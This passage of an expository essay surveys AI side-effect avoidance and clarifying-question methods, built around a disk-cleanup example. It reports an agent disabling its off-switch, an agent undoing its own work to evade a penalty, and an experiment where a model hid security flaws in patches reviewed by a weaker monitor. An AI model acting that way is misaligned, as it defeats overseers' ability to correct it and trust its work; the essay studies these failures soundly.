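All the options come from one reading of the task and one list of possible actions, so a mistake in either affects every option. If the owner meant the share of time that the disk is busy, all three plans solve the wrong problem, however different they are. If the best solution is to move the drafts to another disk, the menu can't include it, because moving files isn't among the four actions.

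Adding more options of the same sort doesn't help. Benoit and colleagues point out that in DivDis, if the right rule isn't among the heads, choosing between them later can't recover it. A feature that every option shares may be a real requirement of the task or may come from something the system left out, and you can't tell which from the options alone.

The system would catch some of these mistakes if it varied its reading of the task as well as the plan. It could include one option for each reading its translations produced, with a line stating what it took "utilization" to mean. It should also let the owner reject every option. A rejection shows that something is missing but not what, and the system should leave the disk unchanged until the owner explains.

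## What should the system leave alone when the task says nothing?

A request to free disk space doesn't mention the owner's thesis, so a system that considers only the request has no reason to spare it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes the general problem in a passage quoted in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). An objective that covers one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", so an agent might disrupt the rest for a tiny advantage. For example, if compressing the logs takes two minutes and deleting the thesis drafts takes one second, a system told to reach the target as fast as possible would delete the drafts.

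The thesis is an unmentioned variable, because a solution could change it but the request doesn't mention it. Deleting it would be a side effect, a change the request didn't include. A conservative default can limit the damage the system does, even though it gives the system no information about what the owner wants.

### Rules that a person writes

Weld and Etzioni gave their software robot two kinds of rule. A dont-disturb rule names a condition, and no action in a plan may make that condition false if it was true at the start. Their example applies to every file f:

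dont-disturb(f is on tape, or f exists)

Under this rule, the robot may delete a file only if the tape holds a copy. The rule forbids only new violations, so the robot doesn't have to recover files that somebody else lost earlier. A robot that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb rule, so two such rules can never conflict.

When an action threatens a rule, the planner has four possible responses. It can disavow the threat if the effect was already true at the start, because the action then changes nothing. If the action does harm only under certain conditions, the planner can confront the threat by making sure those conditions don't hold. It can evade the threat by satisfying the rule another way, such as copying a file to tape. Otherwise it must refuse the action and look for a different one. For a command that deletes a paper, the planner can only evade or refuse, because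 the file exists and the command always removes it.

Copying to tape isn't among the four actions in the disk example, so the planner would not delete the drafts and would look for another plan, such as compressing the logs. If no other plan reached the target, it would reject the whole request, because dont-disturb overrides the goal.

A restore rule is weaker because its condition only has to hold again when the plan ends, and the goal takes priority if the two conflict. For example, a robot that searches old mail may uncompress the files as long as it compresses them again afterward. The planner first finds a way to reach the goal and then adds steps to clean up, abandoning any that turn out to be impossible. Because it plans the clean-up last, it may pick an action it can't clean up after when another would have left nothing to clean. Weld and Etzioni didn't run into this problem in the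 cases they investigated, and they attribute this partly to most software actions being reversible.

A person still has to write the rules. Rules are more useful than a warning in a single request because they apply to every later task. But an owner who forgets to mention the thesis in a request may also forget it when writing the rules.

Some tasks also require using things up. A rule against breaking eggs makes an omelette impossible, but without that rule the robot might break the whole box. Weld and Etzioni considered a third kind of rule, to use as little of a resource as possible, but it could require the planner to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

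### Counting the changes

A default that needs no list is to change as little as possible. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, had a planner minimize the number of facts that its plan changes without the goal requiring it. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, also take the cost of the plan into account. If I is the set of facts that are true at the start and E is the set that are true at the end, the disruption of a plan is the number of facts that belong to only one of the two sets:

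D = |I △ E|

In their example, a truck at C has to take a green package from C to A and a blue package from B to C. If it delivers the blue package first, it finishes at A. The truck and both packages have changed position, so three old facts are no longer true and three new ones are, which makes D 6. If it delivers the green package first, it finishes back at C, so only the packages' positions have changed and D is 4. Both plans take the same number of actions, so a planner that compared only the number of actions would not favor the second.

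The planner minimizes the cost of the actions plus a weight ω times D. Pozanco and colleagues minimize unrequested changes rather than forbid them because, in a large task, nobody can tell in advance which facts can stay as they are without making the task impossible. Minimizing changes leaves a solution whenever the original task had one.

But a count gives every change the same weight. If there are 12 draft files and 40 log files, a planner that minimized the number of changed files would delete the drafts, which is the plan it is most important for a default to prevent.

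The count also depends on what the planner's model can represent. If a model of the disk records each file's name and size but not whether a backup exists, no rule that uses this model can treat the drafts differently from the cache. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect this to matter more as planners learn their models from data. Engineers who write a model by hand usually write the goal alongside it and include only the relevant facts. A learned model may contain many facts that the person setting the goal never considered. That makes incomplete goals more likely, but it also lets the planner detect side effects that the person didn't foresee.

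### Keeping other states within reach

Another approach is to measure what a change makes impossible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) develops a penalty based on this idea. One coauthor, Ramana Kumar, later made the case with Garrabrant for AI systems without human models.

The penalty compares the current state x with a baseline b, the state of the world against which the system measures side effects. Let R(x; s) be 1 if the agent can get from x to state s, and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives a lower value to states that take longer to reach.) If S is the set of all states, the relative reachability penalty is:

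d(x; b) = (1/|S|) × sum over all s in S of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

The penalty is the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. The agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus β times this penalty, where β sets how much side effects count. With a suitable β, an agent will go around a vase to avoid breaking it, because the detour gives up little reward, but it will still break eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

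The disk has 16 states, one for each combination of the four actions, and the agent can reach all 16 from the untouched disk. If it compresses the logs, the penalty is 0, because it can decompress them and so can still reach every state. If it deletes the drafts, it can never return to the eight states in which they exist, so the penalty is 8/16, or 0.5. All eight plans that delete the drafts get this penalty, and the other five get none. The measure distinguishes the recoverable plans without a rule that mentions drafts or backups.

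It is a much poorer measure of how bad a loss is. Suppose the agent can delete each draft separately. Each deletion halves the number of reachable states, so losing n drafts gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The penalty is 0.5 for one draft and above 0.999 for all 12, so losing a thousand files would be penalized hardly any more than losing 12. The penalty is also the same for losing a worthless temporary file with no copy as for losing a chapter of the thesis. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback, but that would bring in a human model.

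An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in gridworlds, small grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal. It can push the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it sideways. Either way, the agent can't restore the exact starting position. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired, the older measure scored 0 and relative reachability scored close to 1.

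### Choosing the baseline

Using the starting state of the world as the baseline, the obvious choice, can give an agent an incentive to prevent changes that other people make. In the sushi gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. But once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent with this baseline has an incentive to take the dish off the belt. Relative reachability scored 0 with this baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. On a shared disk, an agent with a starting-state baseline could have a reason to stop the owner from deleting a folder.

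Weld and Etzioni foresaw a related problem when they considered having their robot clean up after other people. It might tidy up while somebody was still working.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Using it avoids penalizing the agent for what other people do, but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another gridworld, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With the discounted form of relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back. A disk agent might likewise compress the logs, report success and then decompress them.

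Krakovna and colleagues favour the stepwise inaction baseline, which an earlier version of Turner's work introduced. The method compares the current state with the one the agent would be in if it had skipped only its latest action. Each action then incurs its penalty once, and the agent gains nothing by reversing it. Some harm is delayed, as when the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, so the method also simulates both futures, with the agent doing nothing further in either.

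| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the task began | The agent blocks changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the benefit of its own work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent ignores harm that doing nothing would also cause |

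Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the last failure with an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing at any moment, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee inside it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but an equivalent is hard to define for tasks in general.

### Preserving the ability to pursue random goals

Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which measures goals where relative reachability measures states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for a goal the agent might have had. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the method computes:

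penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that an action with a large effect usually affects many goals. A factory robot that breaks a machine interferes with every goal that needs the machine, and the designer's real goal is probably one of them. An agent that stays able to pursue many goals therefore probably stays able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which one is right. Their experiments used 30 random goals by default, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

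AUP's penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent about to be shut down could improve its prospects for nearly every goal by disabling its off-switch, and a penalty on losses alone would allow that. Full AUP got the best outcome in all five gridworld tests. A version that penalized only losses disabled the off-switch, and versions with the starting-state and inaction baselines failed in the ways described above. The original form of relative reachability failed two of the tests, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass them all if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains. Most of AUP's advantage seems to have come from those two choices rather than from measuring goals.

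Penalizing gains can also penalize the requested task. Freeing disk space makes many later tasks easier, so the penalty would apply even when the owner asked the system to free space.

Both methods come from small worlds in which the agent can work out nearly everything. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a disk with only 40 independent yes-or-no features has about a trillion states. AUP avoids that comparison, and Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that it also worked in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. Turner also describes side-effect avoidance as a game in which the AI acts before the person reveals the true objective, so it tries to do well across the plausible ones. If the agent compresses the logs on the disk instead of deleting the drafts,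 it can still act on either answer about the drafts.

### Changes that block other people

Both penalties protect what the agent itself can still do. Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can still use an object it has put on a high shelf, but shorter agents can't. A disk agent could encrypt the thesis with a key only it holds. The agent could restore every page, so by its own measure almost nothing would have changed, but the owner would have lost the thesis.

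Klassen and colleagues also built planners that protect what other agents can do. In their main example, a delivery truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and a beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil. The truck can clean up to three squares. The ordinary plan left both animals unable to reach any of three goals, which included a tree and a fountain, and minimizing the number of changed facts didn't help. When the planner instead minimized the number of blocked goals, it chose squares to clean that left only one goal out of reach.

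They tested ten such problems, plus two copies of one of them with extra objects. In the original ten, other agents had 52 plans they might want to carry out afterward. Ordinary planning blocked 40 of these, minimizing changed facts blocked 33, and minimizing blocked plans blocked 11. Counting changes is a poor substitute for measuring their effect on others. In one problem, minimizing changed facts reduced the side effects from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

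The planner took at least ten times as long when it protected others' plans. It also needed a list of the goals or plans to protect, which is itself a minimal model of the people involved. An incomplete list can make things worse for anyone whose goals are missing from it, as Klassen and colleagues acknowledge.

### How strong should the penalty be?

All of these penalties need a weight, λ, and the result depends heavily on it. In AUP's gridworlds, finishing the task ends the episode, after which the agent can't earn reward for any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing therefore equals the scale it is divided by, so the scaled penalty is 1. Finishing earns a task reward of 1, which makes the total 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that total is negative, so the agent never finishes.

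Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight β by trying eight values, from 0.1 to 300, and keeping the one that performed best on a score the agent couldn't see. That score reflected what the designers really wanted, so β carried some information about people's wishes even though the agent had no human model.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) lets an agent give up to a fixed amount of its expected task reward, called slack, to avoid side effects. If pushing a box around a rug takes ten times as long as pushing it across, the owner may prefer some dirt on the rug. Slack is easier to choose than β because it is in the same units as the task, such as minutes, and doesn't require comparing minutes with dirt. Slack is like the extra cost that energy planners tolerate when they look for alternative designs.

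A more recent approach adjusts the weight during use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start from the AUP penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with any set of scores, such as ratings from several small language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe baseline action. After each action, the system observes a loss, which is 1 if something bad happened and 0 if not, and updates the weight:

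new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes that the user will accept, and η scales each adjustment to λ. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen good outcomes therefore offset one bad one, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near one in 20. Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss can exceed α only by an amount that shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

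They tested this on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the simplest patch served as the safe baseline. With no penalty, 55.0% of the chosen patches had a hidden flaw and 29.0% solved the issue. With a target of 5%, 5.0% had a flaw, but only 14.3% solved the issue, about half as many as with no penalty. Always taking the simplest patch solved 12.0%.

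Overman and Bayati also compared adaptive and fixed weights in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and sparse in winter. The agent does harm by entering a square with animals on it. In a winter example, the fixed-weight agent once waited 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 squares, while the adaptive agent visited 36. In a summer example, the fixed-weight agent did more harm. Over the whole cycle, with nearly equal rates of harmful steps, the adaptive agent received a total reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent received 62.

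This method suits an agent that clears thousands of disks and can learn from small mistakes. It doesn't help the owner whose only thesis is among the 5%, and Overman and Bayati say it isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. It also needs someone or something to judge each outcome. If the owner judges, the system is learning the owner's wishes after the fact. If a language model judges, the level of caution depends on what the model thinks people object to.

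### Reporting changes that nobody requested

A milder option is to let a solution make extra changes but list them for the person. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a tool that takes this approach. It checks programs that language models write in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers.

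Many requests in this field leave details open. A request to create a file, for example, doesn't usually specify who should own it or who may read it. When Councilman and colleagues asked models to write programs that copy a code repository with git, some of the programs installed git first and others relied on it already being there. Either may be fine, depending on the computer. More worryingly, a program that was supposed to lock a user's password also changed the settings for when the user has to reset it.

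Astrogator starts from a formal version of the request in a restricted language close to English, which the user is meant to read and confirm. It works out the effects of both the request and the program without running either, using symbols for unknown facts. The program passes if it makes every change the request requires, even if it makes others. The tool can collect every extra change and every assumption missing from the request. A user would see, for instance, that the program installs git or that it requires git to be installed already.

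The check compares the changes a program makes as well as the final state. Otherwise a program could pass by assuming the requested file already existed.

Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%, across programs that language models wrote for 21 tasks. But Councilman and colleagues didn't use the reports in this evaluation, and they accepted any program that did what the request required, whatever else it did. The results show that a tool can compare a program with a request fairly reliably, but not that people would read the reports or catch a harmful change in them.

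For the disk, a report on a plan that deletes the drafts might read "deletes 12 files with no backup". The report has to appear before the agent acts, because it is of little use after an irreversible change. It also has to group files, since listing each of the 3,000 files in the cache would make the line about the drafts easy to miss. The system can group files by folder or by whether a backup exists, without guessing which ones the owner cares about. Like the count of changes, the report covers only what the tool's model can represent. Astrogator tracks user accounts, for example, but it wouldn't recognise a new account if a program created it by editing the system's password file directly.

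### Where a default goes wrong

A default of "change no file" would block all 13 plans for the disk, while "make only recoverable changes" would allow the five that spare the drafts. But the second default is too strict if the owner wants the disk below 79%, because no plan gets there without deleting the drafts. The system could then relax the default, as a restore rule would, or refuse, as a don't-disturb rule would. Refusing is usually the less harmful mistake when the change is irreversible, because the owner can repeat the request with permission to delete the drafts but can't recover them once they're gone. The system should name the obstacle when it refuses, because an owner told only that the task is impossible may switch the default off.

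A default can also be too loose, even when the agent can undo every change. The program files are recoverable, but if a clinic uses that program to book patients, deleting it for a morning does harm that reinstalling it won't repair. Copying the thesis to a public website leaves every file on the disk unchanged, but nobody can make its readers forget it. A designer could include some of these facts in a stricter model of the world, but would have to think of them first.

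The hardest cases are those where the present state is bad. Suppose the disk will fill up tonight and stop the mail server. A default that treats inaction as harmless puts no penalty on refusing the request, even though the refusal would harm the owner. Overman and Bayati's guarantee assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss, so it doesn't cover this case. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the related criticism that baseline penalties ignore people's preferences and so can discourage good side effects along with bad ones. Leaving things alone works as well as it does partly because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, but a disk that is about to fill up is an exception.

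Sometimes an irreversible change is the purpose of the task. A company that asks an agent to erase a former customer's records doesn't want a copy in a backup folder. Under a restore rule, the agent would erase the records because the goal takes priority. Under a don't-disturb rule that protects files without a backup, it would either refuse or copy the records to tape before deleting them. Copying them would satisfy the rule, but the company would still have the data it wanted to erase.

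## What can the system ask without a theory of the person?

An agent that has to erase a former customer's records could avoid both mistakes by asking the company whether a copy may survive. It can come up with this question without knowing anything about the company, because the possible plans differ in whether a copy survives and the request doesn't settle that.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, give an exact account of questions like this. They treat a task as a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of variables, rules that connect them, the values already known, and a target variable whose value is the answer. In their simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to work out how many she has now. If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, the problem is:

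y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The target y is known if every way of filling in the missing values gives it the same value. In this example y is unknown, because starting with 5 eggs leaves 4 and starting with 12 leaves 11. These two cases show that the task is underspecified, just as the pairs of programs expose a weak specification.

A set of missing values is sufficient if knowing them would determine the target, whatever they turn out to be. The system should ask about a smallest sufficient set, which in this problem contains only x₀. Finding this set uses no facts about Janet's wishes or about the person who set the problem.

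### The questions for the disk

Permissions alone wouldn't determine which plan to use for the full disk, because an owner who allowed everything would permit all 13 plans. Li and colleagues faced the same difficulty with planning problems, and defined the target as the shortest plan rather than any plan that works.

Suppose the disk's owner asks for the fastest way to get below 90%, and has already said that the cache and the program files may go. Deleting the drafts takes one second, compressing the logs takes two minutes, and deleting the cache and program files takes three. The answer now depends on two permissions:

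| May the agent delete the drafts? | May it compress the logs? | Fastest permitted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Delete the drafts |
| No | Yes | Compress the logs |
| No | No | Delete the cache and program files |

Knowing just one of the two permissions doesn't always settle the plan. If the drafts must stay, the agent's plan still depends on whether it may compress the logs, and if it may compress the logs, the plan still depends on whether the drafts must stay. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains both permissions, but the agent may not have to ask about both. If it asks about the drafts first and the owner says yes, it can stop there.

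A program can find the set by testing each missing value alone, then each pair, then each group of three, until it finds a group that fixes the target. For each group, it tries every combination of values that the rules allow and uses a solver to check whether more than one answer remains possible. A faster search often starts from the target and works backward through the rules that mention it. Either way, the work can grow quickly. Forty missing values form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

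### Why language models ask too little

QuestBench tests whether language models can pick the right question from a list when a problem is missing one value. The problems are school mathematics (in words or as equations), logic puzzles about an imaginary person called Alice, and planning tasks that involve stacking blocks whose starting positions are partly unknown. Li and colleagues ran the tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the scores are for models that developers have since replaced. The table shows the scores of models given no worked examples, along with those of a breadth-first search limited to ten steps.

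| | Equations | Word problems | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 98.0% | 91.3% | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96.7% | 84.7% | 37.4% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 86.8% | 27.4% | 24.5% |
| Search, ten steps | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 93.9% |

The mathematics problems have fewer variables and shorter chains of reasoning. A search limited to three steps found the right question for over 86% of them, but for only 39.0% of the logic puzzles and 5.8% of the planning problems. Being able to solve a logic puzzle hardly helped a model choose the right question about it. When Li and colleagues counted only the puzzles that a model could solve when no information was missing, its score rose by about one percentage point at most.

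*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to tasks with up to four missing values. Their benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, gene regulation, medical diagnosis and the game Twenty Questions. In the main test, the model asks one question at a time and decides when to stop.

For most of these subjects, the benchmark records both whether a model gathered enough information to determine the answer and whether its answer was right. On logic puzzles with three missing values, Gemini-3-Flash gathered enough information in 40.5% of runs but answered correctly in 67.5%, so many of its right answers were guesses.

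The models almost always detected that something was missing, but they underestimated how much. For logic puzzles with two missing values, their counts were too low more than four times as often as they were too high. GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.5% of puzzles with one missing value, 50.0% with two and 25.5% with three.

A model that judges it needs only one value will stop asking once it has one. To test how much early stopping mattered, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer that a model gave before it had asked as many questions as there were missing values. On puzzles with three missing values, Qwen3-30B then gathered enough information in 53.2% of runs, up from 27.5%. It could solve nearly all of these puzzles when it had the values, so its main difficulty was judging what it still needed to know. Huang and colleagues point out that a model can assume a value it never asked for, without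 saying so, and then answer confidently. Even with early answers rejected, Qwen3-30B gathered too little information in almost half the runs, so early stopping wasn't its only problem. Rejecting early answers made no significant difference to GPT-5-mini.

GPT-5 gathered enough information in 95.5% of runs on these puzzles, although it was poor at counting beforehand how many facts were missing. It did so partly by asking too many questions, and in 81.5% of runs it kept asking after it had enough information to determine the answer. Those extra questions would waste a real person's time.

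These failures come from the language models rather than the method. In the logic puzzles, a solver computes the sufficient sets and can check after each answer whether the target is known. A system with formal rules can therefore use the solver to choose questions and determine when to stop, and use a language model only to word the questions. But someone has to supply the rules and variables first. Huang and colleagues built each structured problem so that a sufficient set existed. They had no such sets to compute for Twenty Questions, where the model generates its own questions.

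### Asking only for permissions that would help

A real agent might lack permission for thousands of possible changes, most of which it would never have reason to make. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, a 2018 conference paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, shows how an agent can find the few worth asking about. It divides the features of the world into free ones, which the agent may change; locked ones, which it must not change; and unknown ones, which it treats as locked until the user gives permission.

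In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Other routes require opening a door, and the shorter ones also require moving one of two boxes. The building has a third box and another door that are never worth disturbing.

The robot starts by planning as if it had every permission, which gives the route across the carpet. This plan changes the carpet, so the robot adds the carpet to a list of relevant features, locks it and plans again. The new plan moves the first box and opens the door, so both join the list. The robot keeps locking combinations of listed features and replanning until it has covered every combination and no new feature appears. The final list contains the carpet, the two boxes and the door. The third box and the other door never appear, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

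Four features can be locked or unlocked in 16 combinations, but the robot needs to plan for only five. If the best plan with the carpet locked doesn't touch the second box, it remains the best plan when that box is locked too. Zhang and colleagues proved that the procedure finds every plan that could be best under some set of permissions. In the worst case, the work still doubles with each relevant feature.

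The robot may not get to ask about the whole list. Zhang and colleagues consider an agent that already has a safe plan and may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most k features. It chooses the question by minimax regret. For a question Q, the largest regret is:

max over π′ of [V(π′) − V(best plan the agent may use after asking Q)]

Here V is the value of a plan, and π′ is any plan on the robot's list that needs at most k new permissions. The calculation assumes that the user would grant exactly the permissions π′ needs, but the robot learns only about those in Q.

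On the disk, the safe plan is to delete the cache and program files, which takes 180 seconds. Suppose the agent may ask about one permission. If it asks about the logs, the worst case is that the owner would have allowed it to delete the drafts, which would have saved 179 seconds. If it asks about the drafts, the worst case is that the drafts must stay but it could have compressed the logs, which would have saved 60 seconds. The agent therefore asks about the drafts.

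The agent asks about deleting the thesis drafts because deleting them is fast. It doesn't know what a thesis is worth. Most people would find the question absurd, and an owner who receives many like it may start approving them without reading them. The agent can choose a useful question without a model of people, but it can't tell which answers are obvious.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, using 1,500 random layouts. It always found a question with the lowest possible regret, and as k grew, it was much faster than checking every question. A simpler method that built its question greedily did about as well for small k but fell behind as k increased. Approximations are fairly safe here, because a badly chosen question makes the agent miss a chance to improve its plan but doesn't give it permission to change anything.

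### Finding a first safe plan

Sometimes the agent doesn't yet have a safe plan to improve on. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) look for the fewest questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. Suppose the owner wants the disk below 79% full, which requires both deleting the drafts and compressing the logs. If the owner refuses either one, the search ends, so the agent should ask first about the one the owner is more likely to refuse.

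When there are several plans, a useful question makes progress toward both possible outcomes. The agent has found a safe plan once it has every permission that one of the plans needs. It has proved that none exists once the user has refused at least one permission needed by each plan. Zhang and colleagues also list the smallest groups of refusals that would block every plan, because a safe plan exists once the user has granted at least one permission from each group. If p is the probability that the user grants a permission, they score a question about it as:

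p × (share of blocking groups that contain it) + (1 − p) × (share of plans that need it)

Suppose one plan needs permissions A and B and another needs A and C. The blocking groups are A alone, and B with C. If p is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for each of B and C, A scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and B and C each score 0.5. Asking about A first takes 1.7 questions on average. Concentrating on the plan most likely to be safe takes 2.24, because the agent may ask about B and C before finding out that the user refuses A.

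On random grids with 10 to 14 carpets, this score and a more elaborate version needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question, much longer than computing either score.

The probabilities are a simple model of the user, since they predict what the user will allow. The 2018 method doesn't need them. An agent could also set every p to 0.5, and it would still ask about A first in the example with A, B and C. But for the 79% target, the drafts and the logs would tie, and the agent would lose the advantage of asking first about the one the user is more likely to refuse.

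### Asking how much something matters

Permissions aren't enough when every plan has a drawback and the owner has to say which drawbacks are worse. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) handles this case by giving each unknown reward an upper and a lower bound. The system finds the plan with the lowest worst-case regret over all rewards within the bounds. It then asks whether one reward is at least the midpoint of its range, and either answer halves that range.

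People find it hard to put numbers on what they care about, so Regan and Boutilier suggest asking them to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The disk's owner could choose between rebuilding the program files for certain and a one-in-five chance of losing the drafts. Choosing to rebuild would show that the owner considers rebuilding less than a fifth as bad as losing the drafts.

To choose the next question, the system considers its current plan and a rival, the plan that would beat it by the most under some rewards within the bounds. If f and g measure how often each plan takes a given action in a given state, and Δ is the width of the range for that reward, the system asks about the reward with the largest value of:

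max(f × Δ, g × Δ)

A reward that affects neither plan scores zero, however uncertain it is.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, the system needed fewer than 100 questions to find a plan it could prove was best. The ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range reduced the total to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly. The better method learned less about the user's preferences overall because it asked only about those that could change the plan.

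In another test, the system divided computing resources between two servers and asked about roughly 12% of the 900 possible combinations of state and action. The servers answered by running simulations to work out how useful a given allocation would be, so the same procedure can work when no person is involved.

### Is an answer a constraint or evidence?

When the disk's owner says the drafts must stay, the system can treat the answer as a constraint and drop every plan that deletes them, which leaves five of the original 13. The calculation doesn't depend on who answered or why.

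The alternative is to use the answer as evidence about what the owner wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies this idea to the reward function that a designer writes for a robot. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive into the lava.

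Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot reason about how Alice came to write that function. They assume that a designer tends to choose a function that produces good behaviour in the setting the designer had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how much true reward a robot would earn in that setting by following the stated reward, and β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then infers the true reward from the stated one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that this requires a prior probability for each possible true reward. Alice's setting contained no lava, so the reward she wrote fits equally well whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it. The robot can't rule out that lava is terrible, so it goes around the lava.

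This is a human model, because it describes what Alice wants and how she makes mistakes. It also lets the robot draw conclusions about things she never mentioned. After being refused permission to delete the drafts, a disk agent that reasoned this way might infer that the owner would also want to keep a folder of letters. If the agent treated the refusal only as a constraint, the refusal would cover only the drafts. Zhang and colleagues build this restriction into their method by assuming that permission for one feature is not evidence about permission for another.

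A system that asks a question models the person only if it uses the answer to predict something the person hasn't said. Otherwise, the answer just adds a line to the specification that the owner could have written at the start. A list of locked features does represent what the owner wants, but so does the original request, which the system has to store to do the task.

Regan and Boutilier's method comes closer to modeling the person, because its ranges explicitly describe a user's preferences. But each answer only removes the values that contradict it, and the system doesn't guess which remaining value is right. The method meets the weak reading of "without modeling the author", though a strict reader might object to storing the ranges.

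### When the person gets it wrong

A system that uses answers as constraints has no way to discount a mistaken one. If the owner accidentally approves deleting the drafts, the agent has permission and will delete them. When the questions are about amounts, an early mistake can also permanently rule out the true value. If the true value is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 and the user wrongly says it is at least 50, every later question will fall between 50 and 100. Regan and Boutilier leave mistaken answers to future work, though they suggest that an answer of "I'm not sure" could limit the value to a narrow band around the number in the question.

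A system that treats answers as evidence can give less weight to an answer that fits badly with the rest, but this helps only if its account of human error is roughly right. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared two assumptions a robot can make when it learns a goal from someone's behaviour: that the person isn't trying to teach it (literal), or that they choose actions to be informative (pedagogic). Milli and Dragan proved that the literal assumption is more robust to being wrong. This suggests that a more elaborate theory of why somebody acted as they did can make a system more fragile, but it doesn't show that constraints are safer than evidence, because both assumptions are models of the person.

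Misunderstanding is harder to catch than a slip. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user understands each feature the agent asks about. But an owner might approve deleting the drafts, wrongly believing that a backup exists. The agent has information that there is no backup but none about the owner's belief, so it has no reason to correct it. As with a menu of plans, the agent could state in the question that the drafts have no backup. It could also ask for confirmation before any irreversible step and use a solver to check whether a new answer contradicts an earlier one. A mistake that is consistent with everything else the owner has said would still go undetected.

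The system also can't ask about something its model leaves out. In the harder tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot had sensor readings but no category for lava. It still avoided the lava because it planned cautiously around readings unlike any from the setting Alice had designed for. An agent that asks permission to change listed features would have no feature for lava to ask about.

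## Do the choices built into these methods bring the author back in?

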